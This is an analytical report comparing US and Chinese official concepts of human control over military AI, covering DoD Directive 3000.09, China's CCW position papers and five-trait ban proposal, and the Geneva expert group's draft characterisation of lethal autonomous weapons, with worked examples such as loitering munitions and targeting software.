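# US and Chinese Official Concepts of Human Control over Military AI

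## The official texts and the basic terms

Human control over military AI is the idea that people should keep some defined hold over weapons whose software can find targets and attack them. The United States and China both accept the idea in official texts, and for more than a decade governments have discussed a common version of it in Geneva. Each of the three settings has its own phrase:

- The American standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". US weapon designers must make it possible for commanders and operators to exercise that judgment. The rule comes from Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).
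- The Chinese standard is that relevant weapon systems "must be under human control", a line from the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021).
- In Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), campaigners and many governments have long asked for "meaningful human control". Since 2024 negotiators have worked with a compromise, "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

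Requiring human judgment may not be the same as requiring human control. A commander can exercise careful judgment before launching a weapon and then have no further influence over it. An operator with a working abort switch has control over the weapon, but may understand very little about what it is about to hit.

The official texts do not define their key terms. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, pointed out that the US Department of Defense left "appropriate levels of human judgment" unexplained in 2012 and again in 2023. In the *position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016), China dismissed both "human judgement" and "meaningful human control" as vague and asked for a strict definition of the human role. Five years later, China used the phrase "under human control" in another paper, also without defining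 it.

### One drone and three loops

An officer might launch a small drone with a camera and a warhead towards a ten-kilometre stretch of road behind enemy lines, with the instruction to attack tanks. For the next hour the drone flies up and down the road, compares the camera's images with a stored profile of a tank, and dives when the match is close enough. The officer chose the road, the hour and the type of target, but nobody chose the specific tank. Anews, a Turkish news site, writes in its account of the Geneva talks that the person who operates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where.

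This drone is an autonomous weapon in the ordinary sense because, once a person has activated it, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. China's official definition is far narrower. The drone need not contain AI, since a simple sensor and a fixed target profile would be enough. Many military drones are not autonomous weapons, because a remote pilot makes every decision about targets.

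People in the field describe the human's role in terms of a loop, the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and firing. With a human *in* the loop, a drone sends a picture to the officer supervising it and attacks only if the officer approves. With a human *on* the loop, the drone reports that it is about to attack and goes ahead unless the officer calls it off. With the human *out of* the loop, the officer has no part in anything after launch. The arrangement can change in mid-flight. If the enemy jams the radio, an officer who was on the loop is now out of it, unless the designers made the drone break off when it loses the link.

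The loop terms are convenient, and officials use them loosely. They are not among the directive's own categories, which are semi-autonomous weapons, autonomous weapons and, within the autonomous group, weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The terms match these categories only roughly. For example, a homing missile that an operator fires at one chosen tank counts as semi-autonomous, with a human in the loop for the choice of target, even if nobody can call the missile back. The directive allows the Department to build and use weapons of all these kinds, some only after a senior review, so it does not require a human in the loop for every strike.

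American spokesmen sometimes give the impression that the directive requires a human in the loop. In June 2026 NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carried a Bloomberg report on a revision of US targeting doctrine, in which a Pentagon official stated that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That may well describe current practice, but as a statement of policy it goes further than either the directive or the revised doctrine. The revised doctrine anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put a human on the loop at best.

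### The rules of war that already apply

A government's forces must follow international humanitarian law, the rules of war, whatever its policies say about humans "in the loop" or human judgment. Three of the rules matter most here. Distinction means that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, so someone must have good reason to believe that the drone's profile will distinguish a tank from a combine harvester. Proportionality prohibits an attack, even on a real tank, if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive compared with the military advantage, as it may be when the tank is parked beside a full clinic. Precautions in attack are the feasible steps that planners must take to spare civilians, such as checking the road beforehand, choosing an hour when it is empty, and calling off the attack if refugees appear.

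The law places these duties on people. With nobody in or on the loop, the officer has to do the weighing before launch, for every spot on the road and every minute of the hour. That judgment becomes less reliable as the stretch of road and the time period get longer. The International Committee of the Red Cross has warned, in Anews's summary, that autonomous weapons make it hard to comply with the rules that protect civilians because their effects are difficult to predict and limit.

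Washington and Beijing both accept that the law of war governs autonomous weapons. This is the strongest point of agreement in their texts, but they draw different conclusions from it. The US Department of Defense tells anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to follow that law, and has its lawyers review each weapon. In 2016 the Chinese delegation to the CCW doubted that such weapons could distinguish combatants from civilians, said they could not make proportionate decisions, and expected difficulty in holding anyone accountable. It also argued that national weapons reviews, which the United States relies on, could not solve the problem because they differ from state to state and their findings are not legally binding. China therefore asked for a new binding protocol modelled on the one on blinding lasers.

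### Whom each text binds

The directive is an internal Department of Defense order. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, approved the 2023 text. It binds the whole department, including the military departments, the Joint Staff and the combatant commands, and covers weapons from design to use in battle. It assigns duties to specific officials, and a service chief who fielded a weapon without a required approval would be disobeying orders.

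The directive binds only the Department of Defense, not the Central Intelligence Agency, American allies or foreign buyers of American weapons. Because it is not a statute, the leadership that issued it can rewrite it, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". A legislative text, the U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, requires notification of such waivers. The Department reissued the directive in 2023 partly for a bureaucratic reason. Its press release, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, cites the Department's own requirement to renew directives within set periods, along with changes in the world.

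A 2026 dispute showed how little an outsider can rely on such a directive. The AI company Anthropic wanted a contractual assurance that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that the company must allow any use the Pentagon deemed lawful, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The directive could not replace the assurance because it permits autonomous weapons that pass review.

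Diplomats wrote China's papers of 2016, 2018, 2021 and 2022 for other governments, and no Chinese commander has to obey them. In the 2021 paper, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs set out what "countries need to" do, "especially major countries", but assigned no task to any Chinese office. (The AGORA database of AI policy documents misleadingly lists the 2016 paper as "enacted" by the Chinese central government, but a position paper enacts nothing.) International law sometimes holds a state to a public declaration if the state clearly meant to bind itself, but China's papers are appeals to all countries and are hard to read as promises. Other governments can still quote them back at Beijing, which gives the papers some political weight.

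The Geneva texts could one day bind both countries, but they are far from doing so. The CCW is a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its prohibitions are in separate protocols on subjects such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and each protocol binds only the states that consent to it. The parties decide by consensus, so a single objector can block a proposal that nearly all the others support. At the November 2026 review conference, more than 95 countries backed a treaty on autonomous weapons, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, but the conference did not open negotiations on one.

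The detailed work happens in the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, which, despite its name, is a meeting of state delegations. The treaty's parties give the group a mandate for a fixed period, its chair circulates successive drafts (delegates call the current series the rolling text), and the group reports back with whatever it has agreed by consensus. The group cannot make law, so its elements would bind a commander only if the parties adopted them as a protocol, again by consensus, and the commander's own government then accepted that protocol.

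The main dates run as follows.

- 21 November 2012: Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issues the first version of Directive 3000.09.
- 2014: CCW parties hold their first informal expert meeting on autonomous weapons.
- December 2016: China submits its position paper to the CCW's Fifth Review Conference, and the conference sets up the expert group.
- April 2018: China gives the expert group a paper with its own definition of the weapons at issue.
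- February 2020: The Department adopts five ethical principles for AI, among them the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour.
- December 2021: China publishes the paper with the phrase "under human control".
- July 2022: China proposes to divide autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, for prohibition, and acceptable ones, for regulation.
- 25 January 2023: The Department reissues the directive. It keeps the human-judgment standard and adds the ethical principles and a working group to support the reviews.
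- 2024: The expert group starts work on the rolling text.
- 5 June 2026: President Trump orders an update of the directive.
- September 2026: The expert group agrees on a set of elements for an instrument and leaves its legal form open.
- November 2026: The Seventh Review Conference gives the group a further mandate for 2027 and 2028.

### A published procedure beside diplomatic statements

Comparing the two governments therefore means setting a published American procedure beside Chinese diplomatic statements. Very little is public about the internal rules of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) on this subject. No Chinese counterpart to the directive has come to light that publicly tells PLA officers which autonomous weapons need approval and from whom, or what role designers must leave to a human. The 2021 paper recommends accountability mechanisms, operator training and "tiered and categorized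 regulation" for countries in general, but does not state whether China has set them up.

The PLA may have such rules without publishing them. A large military that develops and fields weapons needs some procedure for doing so, and secrecy would hide a strict procedure as well as a lax one. The papers are good evidence of what China wants other states to hear and of what it might sign. They are weak evidence of what happens in a Chinese command post, where commanders may not work under the wording that diplomats use in Geneva.

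The American texts are also only partly public. The targeting doctrine that Bloomberg described is unclassified, but the Pentagon approved the revision in April 2026 without announcing it, and the only edition available to the public dates from 2018. The directive's detail can also make US policy seem clearer than it is. It specifies which three officials must approve a new autonomous weapon, but not how much human judgment is enough for approval. The nearest American equivalent to the Chinese papers is what US diplomats say at the same meetings in Geneva, so those statements are the better basis for comparison.

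### Where the directive stands now

The January 2023 version is the latest one public, and its replacement is overdue. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump gave the secretary of war (the administration now uses "Department of War" as a second name for the Department of Defense) 90 days to issue an update, with yearly reviews after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the memorandum to 5 June 2026, which put the deadline at 3 September.

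Trump's memorandum allows Hegseth to keep the central phrase but does not require him to. The update must ensure "the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command". It must also fit a wider policy under which agencies adopt AI faster, make sure the AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and keep commanders accountable for respecting civil liberties. These requirements do not include human judgment over the use of force.

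No update to the directive appears to have been public by early December, three months after the president's deadline, so on the public record the 2023 text still governs. In late July Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, was still arguing for what a revision should do. On 2 December Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on plans for a new four-star headquarters that would combine the military's scattered drone efforts and reach an initial capability by October 2027. Her story doesn't mention a new directive, though one reporter's omission is weak evidence. The targeting doctrine was revised quietly, and the Department may also have updated the directive without making it public.

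## Which weapons each definition covers

A rule about human control applies only to the weapons its definition covers, so a government with a narrow enough definition can promise very strict control without giving up anything. The three official definitions are also hard to compare because they serve different purposes. The Pentagon uses its categories to decide which rules and approvals a weapon needs. China wrote its list of traits to propose what states should ban. The expert group in Geneva was only trying to agree on which weapons it was discussing.

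### The American categories

The U.S. Department of Defense uses "autonomous weapon" in its ordinary sense, to mean a weapon that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further intervention by an operator. Its directive also covers non-lethal and non-kinetic force, so a microwave weapon that finds drones and burns out their circuits by itself would count just as a missile would.

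Some autonomous weapons are *operator-supervised*, meaning their operators can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon has malfunctioned.

The Department defines a *semi-autonomous* weapon as one intended to attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The weapon may do almost everything else itself, including finding, tracking and identifying possible targets, pointing them out to the operator, ranking the targets the operator has selected, timing the shot, and steering itself in the last seconds.

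The distinction therefore depends on what counts as selecting a target, which the directive's glossary defines precisely. An operator can select a "specific target group", such as one formation of tanks or one flight of aircraft, but a general class of target or a particular model of tank does not count as one. If an officer sends a drone against six tanks waiting at a ford, the officer has selected the targets and the drone is semi-autonomous. If the officer sends it to hit any tank of that model along ten kilometres of road, the drone selects the targets and is autonomous.

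Homing missiles are harder to classify. Some lock on after launch: the missile flies to an area, switches on its seeker and attacks what it detects there. The seeker may be unable to distinguish the tank the crew chose from another one parked nearby. The Department still counts such a missile as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics and procedures make it as likely as possible that only the chosen targets will be in view when the seeker switches on. The classification therefore depends partly on how people use the missile. The procedure is convincing in an empty desert, but on a crowded battlefield the same missile may in effect be selecting its own target.

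The definitions also overlap, because the directive defines an autonomous weapon by whether it can select targets and a semi-autonomous weapon by what the Department intends it to attack. A drone with a dormant ability to choose targets could meet both definitions. The directive partly addresses this by treating a weapon with an autonomous mode as autonomous for senior review, but only if the Department intends the weapon to have that mode.

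Several things are outside the directive altogether:

- autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities
- unarmed platforms, however autonomous
- mines and unexploded ordnance
- unguided munitions, and munitions that an operator guides manually, for example by laser or wire
- autonomous systems that are not weapon systems

The first three exclusions matter most. A program that chose on its own which computer networks to attack would fall outside the directive, even if the attack shut down a hospital's power supply. So does an unarmed reconnaissance drone, even when its pictures lead directly to a strike. A mine is triggered by its victim, with no operator involved, so without the exclusion it would arguably be the oldest autonomous weapon. In Geneva, mines have their own protocol.

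Within those limits, the American human-judgment standard applies to semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones, so an ordinary homing missile has to meet it too. Whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous mainly affects which approvals it needs.

### China's five traits

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) proposes that governments concentrate on weapons with "autonomous killing capabilities", meaning autonomous platforms that carry a lethal payload. In China's view, a reconnaissance drone can be highly autonomous without raising humanitarian concerns, because its autonomy lies outside the "killing chain" of observation, orientation, decision and action. China also wanted the expert group to distinguish automatic weapons from autonomous ones, defensive from offensive, and anti-equipment from anti-personnel. It had asked for similar distinctions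 in its 2016 paper, but did not specify in either paper where to draw the lines.

China then divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. It lists five basic characteristics of an unacceptable weapon:

1. Lethality: the weapon has enough payload, and the means, to kill.
2. Autonomy: people do not intervene in or control the weapon at any stage of its task.
3. Impossibility of termination: once the weapon has started, nobody can stop it.
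4. Indiscriminate killing: the weapon kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
5. Evolution: the weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its functions and capabilities beyond what people expected.

The proposed ban covers only weapons with "all of the five characteristics". A weapon with a working abort switch would fall outside the ban because it lacks the third characteristic, and a weapon whose software stays fixed after launch would fall outside it because it cannot evolve. The fourth characteristic is indiscriminate killing, and a weapon that could only kill indiscriminately would already be unlawful under the rule of distinction, with or without the other four.

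The safer reading is that China's proposed ban covers only weapons with all five listed traits, because the sentence that proposes the ban names all five. Gerald Mako also reads the list as cumulative in *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), an article for the Lieber Institute, West Point's institute on the law of war. China introduces the list with the words "should include but not limited to", which could suggest that weapons with other faults might be added to the ban later. But the five items are traits that a banned weapon has, so requiring a sixth would make the ban cover fewer weapons. China's statement that weapons with all five traits "clearly" carry significant humanitarian risks gives slightly more support to a broader reading, because a weapon with only three or four might also carry those risks, though less clearly. China did not settle the matter. It encouraged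 more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution, but not for the other three traits.

China's April 2018 paper gave almost the same five traits, also as an open list. There they described lethal autonomous weapons in general, so a weapon that lacked one of them was outside the subject. In the 2022 paper they describe only the worst class, and China wants states to regulate the other autonomous weapons. China was therefore willing to discuss a considerably wider range of weapons in 2022, but the range it would ban had hardly changed. The 2022 paper adds that the division into two classes should not hinder further work on the definition.

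China's position also shifted earlier, between 2016 and 2018. In 2016, China doubted whether autonomous weapons in general could distinguish soldiers from civilians. By 2018, its definition required that a weapon kill indiscriminately. Its proposed ban therefore now excludes weapons that are designed to distinguish soldiers from civilians but do so badly, although these were among its concerns in 2016.

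### The acceptable class

Acceptable weapons "could have a high degree of autonomy, but are always under human control". China says this means that people can use them in a secure, credible, reliable and manageable way and suspend them at any time, and that the weapons comply with distinction, proportionality and precaution. This does not require a person to approve each target. A drone could search, choose and attack by itself as long as someone could halt it, so Mako places China's position closer to a human on the loop than to a human in the loop. Each country would decide how to regulate these weapons.

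Some weapons fall into neither the unacceptable nor the acceptable class. An anti-ship missile, for example, might be impossible to recall after launch, yet reliably attack only warships and learn nothing in flight. It is not unacceptable, because it neither kills indiscriminately nor evolves, but nobody can suspend it, so it is not acceptable either. Many existing fire-and-forget weapons are probably in this position. China may regard them as older weapons that don't belong in the discussion, as its diplomats suggested in Geneva in 2026, but the working paper gives no test for deciding which weapons to exclude.

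### The dispute over "identify, select and engage"

The Geneva wording went through many versions. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The group calls this a characterisation because it sets the scope of the discussion and imposes no duties.

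Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reported that the chair had just put the word "identify" back beside "select and engage", and that a few observers thought the text now covered too little. Roughly, to identify is to recognise something as a possible target, to select is to choose it for attack, and to engage is to attack it. If the definition requires a weapon to do all three, it excludes any weapon for which a person does one of them. For example, if analysts mark forty vehicles as enemy trucks and a drone then selects which ones to hit, a definition requiring only "select and engage" would probably cover the drone, but one could argue that adding "identify" excludes it because people identified the trucks.

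Norway had wanted identification to be one alternative among the functions, and on 31 August 2026 it told the expert group that accepting a cumulative list, in which a weapon must perform every function, had been a big concession. (The statements from that day come from the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), which is not an official record.) Italy preferred all three verbs. South Africa went further and proposed "positively identify". Norway objected that this would exclude weapons too crude to identify their targets reliably, even though they give more cause for concern. The American directive uses only two of the verbs, but it differs less from the Geneva text than this suggests, because its glossary defines target selection as the identification of a target for engagement.

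To compensate for the word "identify", the December draft added that a weapon still meets the characterisation if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. By August this had become two sentences, the first of which keeps a weapon within the characterisation when a person designs, programs or otherwise determines "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof". The second excludes a weapon when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets.

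The definition's scope then depended on the word "group". The International Committee of the Red Cross feared that governments would read it to include tanks in general. Pakistan added that military staffs usually define groups of targets by their characteristics, so the second sentence could cancel the first. The definition would then exclude what Pakistan called the paradigm case, a munition that chooses its own targets from a category of objects over a wide area and a long period.

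On 4 September, shortly before the group adopted its report, the chair read out an understanding that supports Pakistan on this point. According to the United Nations transcript, a specific group is one that the personnel have themselves determined, "for example, a particular formation". A system that picks its targets from within a category or class still falls under the characterisation. This is very close to the American glossary, which also gives a formation as an example. The directive and the Geneva text are now about the same on the question that decides most practical cases.

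Brazil raised a problem that this does not solve. An operator might pick one specific target and launch a munition that may circle for hours or even days before finding it. Because the target is specific, the weapon is outside the characterisation, but a market may have opened next to the target by the time of the attack. Existing fire-and-forget weapons fly for a relatively short time, and their operators have a better idea of what they will hit. Brazil therefore wanted the exclusion to apply only when people also determine "the time and circumstances of the engagement". Switzerland agreed, and Norway and Peru were interested. The chair's understandings of 4 September contain nothing about time or circumstances.

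### What makes a weapon lethal

The expert group's mandate concerns *lethal* autonomous weapons, and delegations disagreed for years about what "lethal" adds. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, describes the September 2025 argument. One objection was that lethality is an effect, not a feature of the weapon. The chair tried defining "lethal" as able to kill a person, but later dropped the definition. The December text kept a sentence that still covers a system even if people can use it without killing anyone, for example to destroy objects or cause injury.

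At the August 2026 session, the United States, India and Israel wanted to add "with lethal force" to the opening sentence. That wording would cover fewer weapons than the Department's own directive, which includes non-lethal ones. Russia preferred "causing death to a person". Norway replied that nobody would then know whether a weapon belonged to the class until it had been fired and someone had died.

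China's requests would have changed the text most. It wanted the text to say that these systems "are designed to be used to kill people", and it wanted to delete the sentence about sets of potential targets, which it called vague. China feared that the sentence would cover weapons with human intervention, "for example, missiles". The Americans also disliked part of that sentence, but they offered to replace that part with a clause about setting criteria for the system to engage a target. The American wording would still cover a weapon that searches for anything fitting its criteria, while China's deletion would have left it unclear whether such a weapon was covered. This was the clearest difference between the two delegations on scope.

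The argument about "designed to" is partly about precedent. The protocol on blinding lasers, China's model for a ban, covers lasers "specifically designed" to blind. India thought "designed to" was the better wording here too, but did not insist on it. It distinguished the phrase from "primarily designed to" in the incendiary weapons protocol, a wording that has caused disputes. Norway argued that most weapons are designed to produce some physical effect and can serve several purposes, and that design intent is hard to prove. A test based on killing people would also leave out weapons aimed at vehicles or buildings. Switzerland preferred to look at what a system can do.

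The chair's understanding of 4 September went against China on both points. Under it, the words "is capable of" apply to the characterisation, including the manner of engagement, and neither the purpose of the design nor the weapon's primary function matters. The chair recorded that the group had considered proposals to use those criteria and had not adopted them. The sentence about sets of potential targets remained, including the phrase about characteristics that the United States had opposed.

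China nevertheless joined the consensus, and later that month it welcomed the report at the preparatory meeting for the review conference, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It has thus accepted a description of the subject much broader than its own list of five traits. However, the characterisation creates no obligations, and a further clause lets states modify it or exclude types of weapon later. They have time to do so, since the review conference gave them until 2028 to "elaborate" a possible accord, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

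### Four weapons under three definitions

The table applies the definitions to four systems. The first is a ship's defensive gun that shoots down incoming missiles, set to automatic because the crew would not have time to approve each shot. The second is a loitering munition, which circles over a set area until it finds something that fits its target profile. The third is a drone that homes in on a single vehicle an operator has selected on a screen. The fourth is software that searches sensor data and proposes targets to an officer.

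| System | US directive | China's 2022 classes | Geneva characterisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun in automatic mode | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Not banned; acceptable if the crew can halt it and use it lawfully | Probably inside, though some states would rather leave it out |
| Loitering munition searching a set area | Autonomous | Not banned; in neither class if nobody can halt it | Inside |
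| Drone homing on a target its operator picked | Semi-autonomous | Not banned; perhaps not autonomous at all | Outside |
| Software that proposes targets | Outside if it stands alone; if it is part of a weapon, the weapon can still be semi-autonomous | Outside, as it has no lethal payload | Outside while a person determines each specific target |

The ship's gun is harder to classify than it looks. The crew decides to switch it on, but the gun picks out each incoming object, so it is autonomous under the directive, even though the Department exempts this kind of defence from senior review. China might call it automatic rather than autonomous. The gun is also defensive rather than offensive and targets equipment rather than people, and China has asked for all of these distinctions. In Geneva, some delegations wanted to avoid covering such guns. On the chair's reading, the gun still seems to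 be covered, because it can perform all three functions and the crew has determined only a class of target. Norway was not worried about this, because in its view these guns raise no particular concerns about human judgment and control.

The American and Geneva definitions classify the loitering munition the same way. How many of China's five traits it has depends on whether a radio link lets operators recall it. It has two because it carries a lethal payload and needs no human intervention during its task, and it has a third if it cannot be recalled. Even then, China's ban would not cover it, because it attacks only targets that fit its profile and doesn't evolve.

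The three definitions come closest to agreeing on the homing drone, because a person has chosen its specific target. Only the American directive still imposes a requirement, because its standard of human judgment applies to semi-autonomous weapons. A Geneva instrument built on the characterisation would not cover this drone unless states changed the scope.

Targeting software mostly falls outside all three definitions, although it may influence who is killed more than a missile's seeker does. The Department's AI principles do apply to it and require personnel to use "appropriate levels of judgment and care", but they are much less specific than the directive's rules for weapons. If the software sends its choices directly to an armed drone, with no officer in between, the two together can identify, select and attack targets, and would be an autonomous weapon under the directive.

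In Geneva, states debated how closely a system's parts must be integrated to count as one weapon. Russia wanted to cover systems in which one unit selects the target and another attacks it. Israel worried that the phrase "functionally integrated" would include outside sources of information that are not really part of the weapon. The United States suggested referring to components "whose integrated functions" let the system find and attack a target. Either the Russian or the American approach would probably cover targeting software linked directly to a drone.

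### A ban on weapons nobody would build

None of the four systems comes under China's proposed ban, and it is hard to think of a real weapon that would. Mako calls the threshold "a remarkably narrow line" and notes that China had kept it unchanged through the 2025 sessions. He says it leaves out a wide range of emerging weapons, including many that China is developing, and that some of these could still fail to distinguish civilians or judge proportionality in cluttered surroundings. A military might well want a weapon that is autonomous, and perhaps one that learns. But commanders have their own reasons to avoid a weapon with all five traits, because it kills indiscriminately and could attack their own troops, and they would have no way to shut it off.

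In the 2022 paper, China argued for a narrow ban on the grounds that weapons with autonomy at some links of the killing chain do not necessarily have indiscriminate effects. General prohibitions or restrictions, it said, could undermine countries' "legitimate defense capabilities" and even their right to use the technology peacefully. In August 2026 its delegate repeated the concern about balance, saying that too narrow a scope leaves loopholes and too wide a scope would hold back future technologies. The African states in the CCW similarly asked for rules that do not constrain lawful weapons development for legitimate defence, and India pointed out that the components of these weapons have more peaceful uses than military ones.

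This is a reasonable argument against banning ships' guns, or everything with an autonomous function, but it doesn't explain why a weapon should need all five characteristics before states ban it. A ban on lethal autonomous weapons that nobody can stop and that kill indiscriminately would not cover a defensive gun that its crew can switch off, and it could apply whether or not the weapons also evolve.

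The December 2025 Geneva draft would prohibit the use of lethal autonomous weapons that meet any one of three conditions: they are inherently indiscriminate, they cause unnecessary suffering, or their users cannot otherwise employ them lawfully. The report that China accepted in September also restricts systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Such a rule mostly restates existing law, but it would at least apply to a weapon that met one condition rather than all five.

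## American "human judgment" against "meaningful human control"

At 14:00 a commander approves an attack on the rocket launchers that have been firing on a nearby town. She does not know their exact location, so she sends a loitering munition to a block of farmland five kilometres square, set to hit any truck-mounted launcher it finds there. The munition finds a vehicle that fits its stored profile and dives on it at 14:40. The commander chose the type of target and the area 40 minutes before impact, and she has never seen the vehicle. During those 40 minutes the launchers may have driven away, farm workers may have returned to the fields, or the two sides may have agreed a ceasefire.

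Her approval can be enough to satisfy the American phrase "human judgment". Whether it satisfies "meaningful human control" depends on whose version one uses, and the campaigners who invented that phrase would probably say it does not.

### The American standard, word by word

The sentence on human judgment in the US Department of Defense's directive has hardly changed since *DoDD 3000.09* (2012). It requires the weapon to be designed to "allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force, and almost every word of that requirement is open to interpretation.

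The word "appropriate" makes the required level of human judgment vary from case to case. The fullest official explanation is *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a US working paper for the expert group in Geneva. It describes the term as flexible because no fixed level of judgment suits every weapon, kind of warfare and setting, or even every function within one weapon. In its example, the ship-based Phalanx gun and the land-based Patriot system can hit an incoming missile faster and more accurately than a gunner could by hand, so less human involvement might be more appropriate. In the paper, the United States expects such situations to become more common as engineers improve autonomous functions. The required level of judgment can therefore fall over time without any change to the directive.

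The word "levels" implies that judgment comes in degrees, but the directive defines neither a scale nor a minimum. Commanders exercise some level of judgment whether they study an hour of drone video or glance at a map. Officials have to decide how much is enough for a given weapon.

The American standard doesn't specify when people must exercise judgment. The Department of Defense requires senior officials reviewing a proposed weapon to check that people can exercise judgment in the "envisioned planning and employment processes". In the farmland attack, staff officers exercised judgment when they drew the area on the map, and the commander did so at 14:00. Engineers had done so years earlier when they decided how closely a vehicle must match the profile. The engineers' judgment doesn't strictly count, because the standard names only commanders and operators, but it settles much of what the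 commander is approving. The standard doesn't clearly require anyone to exercise judgment after 14:00.

The word "allow" puts the duty on the people who design the weapon. A weapon meets the requirement if a careful commander could use it with proper judgment, even if a careless one approves strikes without thinking. Other parts of the directive address careless use by requiring users to act with "appropriate care" and the military services to certify that their operators have the training to exercise judgment.

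The closing phrase, "over the use of force", matters as much as the adjective because it does not mention each target or each attack. The omission is intentional, since the 2018 paper describes the standard as a deliberate decision to permit weapons whose programming makes targeting "decisions".

The directive does set one limit that bears on the 40 minutes. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and an area consistent with what the commander and operator intended, or else break off or get more input from the operator. (The 2012 version mentioned only time.) Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, distinguished human control by design from "finger on the button" control during an operation, and they saw the 2012 version of this rule as the point where the directive goes beyond design. But the limit depends on intention, so a munition that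 searches 25 square kilometres for an hour complies if that is what the commander intended.

### Why Washington prefers judgment to control

The 2018 paper mainly argues that more control over a weapon does not always mean more judgment over force. In its example, an operator controls every aspect of a weapon but exercises hardly any judgment, reflexively pressing a button whenever the system recommends a strike. Conversely, a system that takes over routine tasks can leave the operator more time to understand the wider situation.

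The paper goes further and argues that taking control away from people can sometimes carry out their intentions better. It cites the US Air Force's automatic system for avoiding collisions with the ground. When a crash is imminent, the system briefly takes control from the pilot, pulls the aircraft clear as the pilot would want, and then returns control.

This example illustrates the principle well, but it is a favourable case because almost every pilot wants to avoid the ground in almost every situation, so the engineers could program that intention in advance. The commander's intention for her munition depends on what is next to the launcher at 14:40, which nobody knew when she approved the attack.

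The United States also argued that "smart" weapons have given states more control over force. Hellfire and Javelin missiles home in on targets that a person has identified. The HARM anti-radar missile and the SMArt 155 artillery shell can sense categories of target and guide themselves to one. In the American view, a projectile that "selects" a target this way carries out the decision of the people who fired it, who have not delegated that decision to a machine.

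HARM and SMArt 155 are the relevant comparisons for the farmland attack because in each case nobody has to pick out the individual target. An anti-radar missile has an advantage over the munition, though, because civilians seldom own anything that transmits like a military radar, whereas a truck-mounted rocket launcher can look much like other truck loads from above. The American argument is therefore convincing for targets with a distinctive signature, but becomes weaker the more that signature resembles those of civilian objects.

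The US position also has a legal side. According to the 2018 paper, existing weapons treaties seek to secure distinction, proportionality and precautions, and human control is one useful means of doing so rather than an aim in itself. A US statement to the expert group, *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), repeated the point. The United States (2019) had also argued that the new technologies could strengthen compliance with the law, for example by reducing civilian casualties and making incidents easier to investigate. It also objected on practical grounds that control systems differ so much between weapons that little could be learned from a common standard, which technology would soon make obsolete.

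In the 2018 paper, the Department counts an attack as "unintended" if the facts have changed significantly since someone authorised it, even when the target itself was authorised. The paper gives a ceasefire as an example of such a change. If the two sides agree a ceasefire at 14:20, the strike at 14:40 is unintended by the Department's definition. The paper's remedy is the time limit, but a one-hour limit would not prevent this strike. Preventing it would require someone who could still contact the munition. Washington's case against a control standard centres on carrying out the commander's intent, but that aim is also a reason to want control after launch, at least over weapons that search for a long time.

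### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" began in a dispute about British policy. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor, promised Parliament that the operation of weapon systems "will always be under human control", nearly the words that China would use in 2021. But Ministry of Defence doctrine from 2011 had described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, and said that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step". This would be entirely legal, the ministry wrote, if the system assessed the legal principles properly.

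That is more or less the farmland attack. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by a British campaign group, pointed out that the minister's promise might not exclude it. Some human always sets some parameters for an autonomous weapon, so a promise of "human control" with nothing added can be true of almost any weapon. The group called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and gave three requirements:

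- Information: the people planning the attack have adequate information about the target area, the reason why any specific object has come up as a target, the aim of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects.
- Action: a human operator starts the attack by a positive act.
- Accountability: those who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

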